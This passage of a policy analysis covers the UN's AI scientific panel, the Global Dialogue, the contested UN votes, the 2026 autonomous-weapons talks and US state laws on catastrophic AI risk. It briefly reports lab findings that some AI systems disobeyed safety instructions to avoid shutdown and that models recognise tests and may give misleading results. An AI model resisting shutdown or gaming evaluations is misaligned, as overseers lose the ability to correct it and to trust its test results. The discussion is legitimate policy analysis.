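Leicht mostly objects that a treaty will not happen, whereas McBride and Thierer, writing eight months before the call appeared, worried about the effects of having one. They argue that a flawed agreement could damage the peace, security or prosperity it was meant to advance. They expect authoritarian governments to ignore the limits and use the negotiations to weaken international norms, while the US complies and loses its lead. They also fear that limits on what AI can do would restrict speech. Their conclusion depends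 on American leadership being the safer outcome. People who think any developer could lose control of its system have no reason to accept that premise.

The campaign cites the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that rivals can agree on red lines. A LessWrong reader objected that the treaty lacked adequate verification and that the Soviet Union had not complied with it. An organiser replied that the team knew this history and had therefore asked for enforcement and verification. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the campaign's website also cites, is a better model because its inspectors oversaw the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. However, a state could still hide weapons by not declaring them.

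A treaty could also do harm even if everyone obeyed it. If the replication rule applied only when a company's own tests showed that a model could copy itself, the company would have a reason to test less. To prevent this, the treaty would have to give outside inspectors the right to run the tests.

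## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

To draft a ban on self-replicating AI, governments would need some shared view of what current systems can do and somewhere to negotiate. The UN now has a scientific panel that reviews the research and an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss it. Neither can make rules, and the US opposes both. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) nevertheless warned of possible catastrophe, a warning that governments had left out of their declarations in Paris and New Delhi.

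### What the General Assembly set up

The UN General Assembly decided in September 2024 to create the two bodies, as part of an agreement called the Global Digital Compact. It settled the details on 26 August 2025 in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325. It adopted the text without a vote, according to its record.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years and speak only for themselves. They review existing research and publish one summary report a year, with shorter briefs on single subjects when they see a need. The Assembly told them to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, they may tell governments that a safety test is unreliable, but they may not tell them to ban models that fail it. They have no power to inspect a company or demand its data.

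The Dialogue lasts at most two days a year and is held alongside an existing UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. Companies and campaigners attend along with governments. The Assembly listed seven subjects for discussion, including safe and trustworthy AI, human rights, open-source software and developing countries' lack of computing power and skills. Two chairs write a summary afterwards, which no government has to accept. The chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, must also consult governments and try to reach "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI, which is the nearest thing to a negotiation in the whole arrangement.

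The Assembly also excluded military AI from both bodies' remits. The panel took this to exclude some of the risk from chemical and biological weapons too, so it could not cover some of the catastrophic risks from AI that worry people. Money is another constraint, because the Assembly asked the UN's staff to support the work from existing resources and invited states, companies and foundations to donate. The Assembly may reconsider both bodies' terms during its 2027–28 session.

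An earlier draft of the resolution planned a more ambitious forum. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the Assembly that would have met twice a year to discuss and comment on the panel's work. It would also have elected ten government nominees to a committee that helped appoint the panel. The final resolution contains neither the plenary nor the committee. Advocates of binding rules lost a regular meeting of governments that might have grown into a place to negotiate. The scientists may have gained, because governments ended up with less control over who joined the panel.

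### Choosing the forty

More than 2,600 people were candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the UN General Assembly appointed all 40. The Assembly had told him to look for expertise in AI and related fields, to balance regions, disciplines and the sexes, and to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest.

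These rules answer part of the charge of manufactured consensus, because anyone can find out who chose the members and by what criteria. But the criteria produce a panel that represents countries better than it represents the field. The 40 members come from 37 countries, and only the US, China and Germany have two each. According to the panel, American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and the US has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* describes the two Americans as a specialist in data mining and high-performance computing and a retired professor of linguistics. Nationality is a poor guide to where people work, so the panel may know more about the leading laboratories than its list of countries suggests.

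Sceptics have a stronger case against the choice of chairs. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Statement on Superintelligence, and Maria Ressa, who had announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They won an election among 40 colleagues, which suggests that the others did not think this disqualified them, but people who distrusted the earlier texts will notice the same names. The panel also cites the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, for several of its main points about risk and governance, so where the two reports agree, they should not be counted as two independent findings.

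### The vote of 117 to 2

The appointments would normally have been a formality, but on 12 February 2026 the US asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the US and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not vote.

The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN’s mandate and competence" in a speech reported in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the organisation to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that she said would decide economic and strategic competition.

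This is wrong as a description of the panel, which can't regulate anything, but it is more reasonable as a prediction. The UN's climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed a climate treaty two years later, so a US official who wants no treaty on AI has some reason to object at the scientific stage. It is odder that the objection came so late. The Trump administration had been in office for seven months when the Assembly created both bodies, and nobody forced a vote then. The representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted", which leaves open whether a different panel would have been acceptable.

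Ukraine supported having a panel but objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, because it considered his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, a possible conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject him without rejecting the other 39.

Because the UN decided by majority vote, the US could not stop the appointments by itself, as it could have under a consensus rule. But 117 governments cannot make American officials use the panel's work. The governments that spoke in support of the panel also wanted different things from it. The EU asked for scientific excellence and independence. China wanted help for developing countries to build their own AI capacity to be a "core issue", and Iran wanted developing countries to have a voice. Britain asked the members to agree on how to write their reports and manage differences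 of opinion, and to publish the procedure.

### What the panel wrote

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members were appointed. Most of the report covers topics other than loss of control, including farming, schools, jobs, deepfakes, sexual images of children and languages that AI systems handle badly. In Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. The panel's chairs worry about catastrophe too, but the report gives attention to the kinds of harm that critics of the extinction statement had wanted discussed.

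The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI discusses catastrophe briefly, warning that the gap between AI's capabilities and people's methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In the same paragraph, it writes, "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking."

The panel points out that companies are giving AI agents more and more autonomy, and that in laboratory tests some AI systems have disobeyed their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The leading models are also getting better at recognising tests and could give misleading results, so a good score may not mean that a model is safe. AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, and the panel thinks it makes loss of control more likely, because systems that might eventually outsmart people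 would be harder to control.

This is close to what safety advocates have argued for years. In one place the panel nearly makes a recommendation, writing that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting should ensure that society does not "build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". Taken literally, that would rule out building some systems, which is surprising from a body that may not prescribe policy.

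Other choices make the warning easier to ignore. The panel never mentions human extinction in its findings, gives no probability for a catastrophe, and doesn't say when one might happen. It also describes methods of control as "lacking" in the summary but only "underdeveloped" in a later chapter, so a government can quote whichever suits it.

### What the chairs said at the launch

Both chairs went further than the report when the United Nations (2026) quoted them in its announcement. Bengio said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI "will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". The panel wrote that nobody can guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, which is a smaller claim because an agent can break an instruction without hurting anyone. The panel does warn of catastrophe three sentences earlier, but Bengio combined the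 two points.

Ressa went further still, saying that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high and that the forces driving AI forward would not deliver its benefits. The panel says nothing about a risk to the species. It documents the power of a few companies in detail, but it doesn't conclude that they will fail to deliver those benefits.

This gap may show that the report was diluted, since the chairs believe something stronger than they could get into it. Or Bengio and Ressa may be more worried than the other 38 members, in which case the milder text represents the panel more accurately than the chairs' statements do. The members could settle this by anonymously estimating the probability of a catastrophe. If the typical estimate were close to the 10% that AI Impacts found among researchers, a report without a figure would have left out something governments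 need to know. If most members thought the danger remote, even the phrase "catastrophic outcomes" would be a concession to the chairs.

The panel describes its report as a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. This disclaimer covers the whole report, so a reader cannot tell whether members disagreed about loss of control or about crop forecasts.

### How climate scientists came to understate extremes

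Climate science has a longer record of consensus reports, which gives some reason to expect understatement. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues criticised how the UN's climate panel had handled sea-level rise that year. The panel projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea because existing models could not represent it well. The panel disclosed the omission, but a planner who looked only at the range could easily mistake 59 centimetres for the worst case.

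The authors gave numbers for the effects they knew how to calculate, and added only a caveat about the ice because they could not agree on it, so nobody had to suppress anything. Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that the agreed numbers then stick in policymakers' minds, and that governments by then needed a full account of the uncertainty more than another consensus.

In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse and colleagues reviewed comparisons between earlier projections and what later happened. They found that climate scientists had underestimated several important changes and had overestimated changes less often. They blamed professional norms as well as committees, arguing that scientists value restraint and distrust emotion, and so tend to demand more evidence for an alarming claim than for a reassuring one. If that is right, a cautious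 scientist writing alone could make the same mistake.

For example, suppose a report's 40 authors agree that AI will cause 10 units of ordinary harm but disagree about the probability of a catastrophe that would cause 1,000 units. Twenty put it at 0.1%, which adds 1 unit to the harm they expect, and twenty put it at 10%, which adds 100. On average, the authors expect about 60 units in total, but if the report gives only the number they all accept, readers will plan for 10.

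The AI panel's treatment of economics differs from its treatment of loss of control in much the same way. Its economic forecasts range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. The second outcome is as dramatic as anything in the report, but the panel can give figures because an economist has modelled it. The panel is just as exact about education, where researchers can run experiments. In a trial with nearly a thousand school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved results in maths practice by 48%, and a tutor that gave only hints improved them by 127%. The students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse when researchers tested them later. Researchers cannot run such a trial of a catastrophe, and the panel says only what "may" happen.

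The panel also lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, the environment and biological weapons. Loss of control is not on the list. Elsewhere, the panel describes controlling AI agents as an unsolved problem, but it never explains what the evidence does and does not show about how likely a catastrophe is.

All of this is avoidable. In the example, the authors could print both probabilities and say how many of them hold each. Readers would then know that half the authors expect something much worse than 10 units, and no author would have to endorse a figure they reject. The AI panel's members already describe their job as documenting scientific disagreement as well as consensus, so they need no new mandate, and their report on economics shows that they know how to do it. A government that dislikes the warning could quote only the low figure, but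 it can already quote only the word "underdeveloped".

The climate record doesn't prove that the AI panel made the same mistake. Brysse and colleagues could compare projections with measured temperatures and sea levels, but there is no series of AI catastrophes to compare with forecasts. The panel's chairs are also campaigners, which could make a report more dramatic. The panel was cautious, and on loss of control it left out the disagreement that its readers most needed to see. Only that omission counts as dilution, since 40 people from 37 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and the US, still agreed on the warning itself.

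### Which AI, whose power and whose forum

Critics who do not worry about catastrophe can find other weaknesses in the report, starting with its definition of AI. The panel defines AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act", which includes both a chatbot and a program that reads eye scans. The report distinguishes general-purpose from task-specific systems and says it is mainly about the general-purpose kind, but much of its best evidence of benefit comes from specialised tools. One has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, and another, AlphaFold, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. A minister who reads only the summary could credit chatbots with what these tools achieved.

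The summary is also less careful than the chapters. In it, the panel writes that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the economics chapter, the figure is roughly 60%, the starting year is 1940, and the claim covers only the United States. The slip does little harm, but the summary is the part most officials will read, and the claim is there to reassure them that technology creates jobs.

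The panel reports that private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. At several steps in the supply chain, including chip design and the machines that print chips, a single company holds at least 80% of the world market. AI companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, and the panel writes that without independent assessment, assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". It suggests wider access to computing power, regional safety institutes and money for countries that lag behind, but it doesn't propose breaking up or licensing the companies. The ban on prescribing policy probably explains some of this restraint, though the panel still wrote about systems that society should not build.

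Despite the ban, the panel also took a side on the UN itself. It starts from the premise that the UN is the "foremost global forum" for risks of this scale, and it calls a UN platform a promising place for companies, governments and scientists to talk. Many governments would agree, but the US had rejected this claim in February, and research on AI cannot settle it. Because the UN appointed the panel's scientists, their support for the UN gives hostile officials an easy reason to dismiss the rest of what the panel says.

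Governments edit the climate panel's summaries, but the AI panel decided alone what to include, so the least ambitious government could not weaken its warning. However, no government has approved anything the AI panel wrote, whereas a government that has approved a climate summary finds it awkward to deny the contents later.

### Geneva, 6 and 7 July

The panel's report was the main new material for the first Dialogue, which met in Geneva five days after the launch. Estonia and El Salvador provided the chairs. The United Nations expected more than 30 of the panel's members to attend, so officials from countries without their own AI experts had a chance to question some of them. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Attending the Dialogue was worthwhile for these countries regardless of what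 it decided.

The Dialogue could not decide much, because the Assembly had provided for speeches, a presentation by the panel and a summary by the chairs, but not for any text that governments would adopt. At most, the chairs could record that some speakers wanted red lines, which is much less than the red lines campaign had hoped for from Geneva. The Dialogue drew attention to the panel's findings but left any agreement to the consultations planned for 2027.

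The panel's findings will have aged by the next Dialogue, which is set for May 2027, ten months after the first, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The panel reports that the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If the trend continues, those tasks will be about 2.7 to 5.7 times as long when governments meet again. The panel can publish briefs in the meantime, and it has since written one on AI agents, but the dates of the governments' meetings are fixed.

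### The vote of 79 to 57

In November 2026 Russia introduced a draft resolution on supporting the work of the panel and the Dialogue. It did so in the General Assembly's Second Committee, where all UN members discuss economic and development questions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). Its 13 paragraphs affirm the UN's central role in discussing AI. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, the draft leaves out military uses, as the 2025 resolution did.

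The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Russian reports give 42. The UN's figure looks right because it brings the total to 183 countries, about as many as took part in the votes on trade and dust storms covered in the same press release.

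The opponents gave several reasons. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was meant to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had properly discussed it. That process was probably the review of the Global Digital Compact, during which the Assembly can decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Britain said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus. The US complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

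Russia denied that it was creating duplicate processes. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western countries of using pretexts to delay important decisions. Cuba said developing countries needed a real role in making AI and in setting its rules. Mexico and Zambia had other concerns. Mexico voted for the draft but asked everyone to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue, and Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

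Support had fallen from 117 votes in February to 79 in November, and opposition had risen from 2 to 57. The new opponents seem to have objected to Russia's attempt to shape the two bodies before the review, not to the bodies themselves. In February the EU had welcomed the panel in a statement that also spoke for Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Norway, all of which opposed the Russian draft in November. Of the November opponents, only the US and Paraguay had also voted against the panel's members in February.

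The vote weakens a claim that the UN's defenders often make, that the UN can speak for the world on AI because every country belongs to it. Chumakov said that most delegations did not believe the Western arguments, but only 43% of the countries that took part voted in favour, 79 in all. 72news' *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reports that the supporters included India, China and Brazil, so they can reply that they represent a large share of humanity. The opponents included the US, which has three quarters of the computing power in the panel's count. Universal membership gives the UN a good claim to be the place where every country may speak, but a text that 57 countries rejected lacks the authority of a consensus, and even a consensus text would not bind the US.

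The draft goes to the full Assembly in December. It would not be binding, and its supporters are mostly interested in access to AI, so it has little direct bearing on catastrophic risk. The danger for people who value the panel's warnings is in the review. A majority could extend the panel over Western objections, just as a majority appointed its members over American objections. But if European governments came to see the panel as a Russian cause, the scientists would lose the readers most likely to turn a warning into law.

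## The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so any one of 128 countries can block a decision. The General Assembly, by contrast, decides by vote, and it outvoted the United States over the scientific panel. Diplomats have met on autonomous weapons since 2014, longer than on any other danger from AI, and their talks are the best record of what happens to a warning when every government has to accept the wording. In November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, they gave themselves two more years to write an accord and left open whether it would be binding.

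An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving the strike. Once activated, it compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target, so the operator may not know what it will hit, or when or where. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that many military drones are not autonomous, because a remote operator chooses the target, and that an autonomous weapon does not have to use AI.

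### Thirteen years under a consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its rules are in separate protocols on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and campaigners want a new one on autonomous weapons. New protocols are rare. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on one in The Guardian, says there has been no new law regulating a weapon in 30 years, though the parties did agree in 2003 on rules for clearing unexploded ordnance. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers shows that consensus can produce a real prohibition, at least of a weapon that armies have not yet come to rely on.

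In 2013 the parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Unlike the members of the UN's AI panel, these experts represent their governments.

AI researchers tried to speed up the talks. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by thousands of researchers, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. In 2017 the founders of 116 robotics and AI companies wrote directly to the convention's parties, asking for protection from the danger but not specifically for a ban. The signatories of a 2018 pledge promised not to help build such weapons, a stronger commitment than the executives who signed the extinction statement made. The letters publicized the issue, but governments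 had put it on their agenda before the first one appeared, and the main military powers continued to oppose a treaty.

The parties hold a review conference every five years. In 2021 dozens of countries wanted a ban, but the US, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and the conference agreed only that the experts should continue their work. In October 2023 Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a treaty by 2026. The parties responded by giving the experts until 2026 to formulate "elements of an instrument". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots alleged in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* that the long mandate was meant to keep the subject away from the General Assembly, where no country has a veto.

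In one week of March 2026, the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair in a UN transcript, but Human Rights Watch (2026) called it "significantly watered down".

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* describes a dispute over the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Austria and Belgium defended the phrase as a compromise, although they would have preferred to add "meaningful", the word that the researchers had used in 2015. Israel, Russia and the US opposed even this milder phrase, and the US argued that existing law contained no such requirement.

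### The week in Geneva

Before the review conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The Red Cross and campaigners wanted the negotiations finished within a year. Nearly 100 countries supported binding rules, by Mother Jones' count, while the US, Russia and Israel opposed them.

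On the Monday, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. The objection prevented the conference from adopting an agenda, and its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, moved the discussion behind closed doors. A year earlier, Australia (2025) had already submitted a paper on behalf of 49 other governments protesting against attempts to exclude observers. The parties' annual meeting that November lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, and skipped the general debate.

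KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the US proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines. On Thursday, Russia repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. The talks ran past their Friday evening deadline and had to move from the main hall to a smaller room upstairs, where delegates crowded around the Russian representative. A group of 15 later conferred, and the delegates announced a compromise at about half past four on Saturday morning.

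Diplomats at the talks disagreed about whether Russia alone was to blame. One quoted in HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* said that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. But Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding agreement.

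Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a joint paper, backed by 44 governments including France and Germany, on the experts' draft. The draft did not settle whether the rules would be binding, so a government could support it without committing to a treaty. During the conference, France sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding measures. Under the consensus rule, one objection is enough to block a decision, so once Russia had objected, other opponents did not need to. This makes it hard to tell how many of the draft's supporters would have voted against a treaty.

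### "Elaborate"

Campaigners complained that governments had watered down the mandate. The surviving descriptions of earlier mandates and proposals allow a partial check.

| Text | What states would do | Intended product | Time allowed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 mandate | Elaborate by consensus | Possible measures | No target date | Open |
| 2023 mandate | Formulate by consensus | Elements of an instrument | Until 2026 | Open |
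| Red Cross request, 2026 | Negotiate | An instrument | During 2027 | Binding |
| US proposal, November 2026 | Discuss | Guidelines | Five years | Non-binding |
| Draft of 20 November 2026 | Negotiate | A framework protocol, mostly restating existing law | Not reported | No immediate work on new binding rules |
| Adopted on 21 November 2026 | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument | Two years | Open |

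According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, Thöni told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Its replacement, "elaborate", had appeared five years earlier in the 2021 mandate, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, gives as to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Since then, governments have changed the verb's object from measures to elements of an instrument, and then to an instrument.

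A mandate to "elaborate" a text can lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and governments adopted one five years later. But that committee's mandate specified a convention, whereas the weapons experts' mandate requires only that they produce an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. They must also do both by consensus.

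The Friday draft contained the word "negotiate", but it was not clearly better for campaigners than the final text. Its proposed protocol would mainly have written down how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, with further rules to come later, "where appropriate". Magnus Løvold of the Lex International Fund, which finances work on international law, told Reuters that the draft looked designed to trap the talks in a "dysfunctional consensus process" (*Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, The Straits Times). The final text drops the promise to negotiate, but Thöni said the work would clarify which weapons states could prohibit and which they could regulate.

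### Progress or delay

Thöni and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". Nakamitsu acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026, but argued in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that a binding treaty was still possible. She was disappointed that the procedural disputes had kept the review conference from assessing how well states were carrying out the convention.

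Her claim of progress has some support. The US had wanted five years and no binding rules, and it accepted two years with binding rules still possible. That is more than the least ambitious government first offered, which seems to count against Underdal's law. However, an opening offer is not necessarily a government's limit, and the US gave up little, because it and Russia have agreed to discuss an instrument that either can block in 2028.

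Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate" and warned that armies were already using the technology. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said it lacked the steps needed to adopt new rules. Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, said it meant "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Tegmark, also quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year".

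The critics' best argument is that delay favours the armies developing the weapons. When the talks began, autonomous weapons were largely a future threat, but Mother Jones reports that many drones in the Russia-Ukraine war now have software that takes over for the last 500 metres of an attack. Armies that have trained with such weapons and bought them in large numbers will find them harder to give up. The often-quoted figure that drones caused more than 80% of civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026 is weaker evidence, because it includes drones that people steered.

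A General Assembly committee first voted on autonomous weapons in 2023, approving a resolution by 164 to 5 with eight abstentions. The UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* does not list the US among the opponents or abstainers. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations. Despite three years of large majorities, this time the US and Israel voted against it, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

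### Ways round a veto

Stop Killer Robots (2026) notes that Article 8 of the convention itself lets a majority of the parties, at least 65, convene a conference to negotiate a protocol. By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate, but some may not be willing to force a conference on the US and Russia. The parties must also adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the convention, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980, so a reluctant state could argue that it could still veto the protocol.

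The General Assembly could launch negotiations by majority vote. Supporters of negotiations have had the votes for years but have not used them. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports that 166 countries backed that year's resolution, which arranged only informal consultations because a few states, notably the US, strongly opposed a negotiating mandate. Those states had no veto, so the sponsors presumably weakened the text to keep the support of as many countries as possible. When a majority wants the major powers to take part, it can end up acting as if it needed their consent.

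Willing governments could instead negotiate a treaty outside the Geneva forum, as they did for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. In 2006 Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden asked the forum for a mandate to negotiate on these weapons, in a paper reproduced in Human Rights Watch's *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument*. The forum did not grant it, so Norway hosted talks elsewhere, and willing states adopted a ban in 2008. Four of the six were also among the seven that proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons in 2026, so they are familiar with this option. The new mandate makes that route harder to take, because cautious governments can now say that the official talks deserve two more years.

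### What a ban without the major powers can do

In 2021 some diplomats told reporters that a ban would matter little if the countries adopting it did not make autonomous weapons (Vårt Land, *Null framgang i arbeidet for å forby drapsroboter*, 2021). The 1997 landmine treaty is the best reply to this criticism. The US, Russia and China never joined, but more than 160 countries did, and they destroyed over 50 million stockpiled mines. Legal trade in the weapon nearly stopped. The US avoided using anti-personnel mines for many years, which suggests that a ban can affect a country that rejects it, though American commanders had other weapons for most purposes.

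The restraint weakened when governments felt they needed mines again. Russia has laid them widely in Ukraine, and the US sent some to Ukrainian forces in 2024. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. The mines destroyed earlier are still gone, and for years fewer people stepped on mines. But the treaty works partly through shame, which influences a government less when it fears invasion.

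The nuclear ban treaty of 2017 prohibits a weapon that its owners consider indispensable. In all, 122 countries voted to adopt it, and Fihn led the campaign that won a Nobel Peace Prize for promoting it. Its members have a legal duty never to acquire nuclear weapons, and some investors cite it when they refuse to finance manufacturers. But no nuclear-armed state has joined it or given up a warhead because of it.

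Many autonomous weapons are cheap, like mines, and Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute says that individuals and criminal groups can buy or build some of them. A ban joined only by willing states could therefore close off many suppliers and make it harder for smaller armies and armed groups to obtain these weapons. It would do much less to restrain the US, Russia and Israel, which expect a military advantage from them. Antena 3 reports that Ukraine supports a new protocol, which suggests that even a country at war may accept limits, though perhaps only if its enemy does too.

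### From weapons to frontier AI

A treaty joined only by willing countries would achieve less for frontier AI than it did for landmines. Many of the countries that banned mines had made or stockpiled them, so they had mines to destroy. Countries other than the US and China have little frontier AI to give up, and the US and China both expect military and commercial advantages from theirs.

Frontier AI has few developers, though, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing could cover most of the dangerous development without 126 other signatures. An agreement between them on autonomous weapons would leave dozens of manufacturers untouched. The US said that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control over autonomous weapons during the week of the Geneva conference. A similar conversation about frontier AI could matter more than anything the 128 parties adopt, at least until other countries'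 developers catch up.

Verification is difficult for both autonomous weapons and frontier models. A drone that waits for a person to approve each strike can be physically identical to one that does not, and the difference may be a software setting that a soldier can change in the field. Inspectors would have trouble proving afterwards which setting the soldier had used. Training a frontier model takes a large concentration of chips and electricity, which outsiders have some chance of finding. They would still need access to the computers to learn what the model could do, and they might miss later improvements that needed less computing power.

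The two dangers also fall on different people. An army that uses an autonomous weapon mostly endangers its enemy and nearby civilians, so a ban would require it to give up an advantage for someone else's benefit. A company that loses control of a powerful AI system endangers its own country as well. The US and China therefore have a selfish reason to limit frontier AI that they don't have for weapons, provided they believe the danger is real and can check each other's compliance. The Red Cross has begun to connect the two subjects. In a statement quoted in ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026), it argued that rules on autonomous weapons had become more urgent as AI systems proved able to act beyond the control of their developers, testers and users. An army that came to fear losing control of its own weapons would have a reason to want the treaty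 it now resists.

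## State laws and direct lobbying as a comparison

Lobbying for binding laws is the main alternative to consensus statements and UN forums. Three American states adopted laws on catastrophic risk from AI between September 2025 and July 2026. California's had applied to AI companies there for almost eleven months by November 2026, when diplomats in Geneva were arguing over the word "negotiate."

### Three laws and the bill that failed

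California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely and to use an outside auditor, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, includes his veto message. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted a law based on evidence and thought that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

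The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, then introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, as amended in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copy much of SB 53's text. All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control.

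| Bill or law | Developers covered | Strictest duty | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Withhold models that pose unreasonable risk | – | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Over 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and obey a safety framework | 15 days | $1 million | January 2026 |
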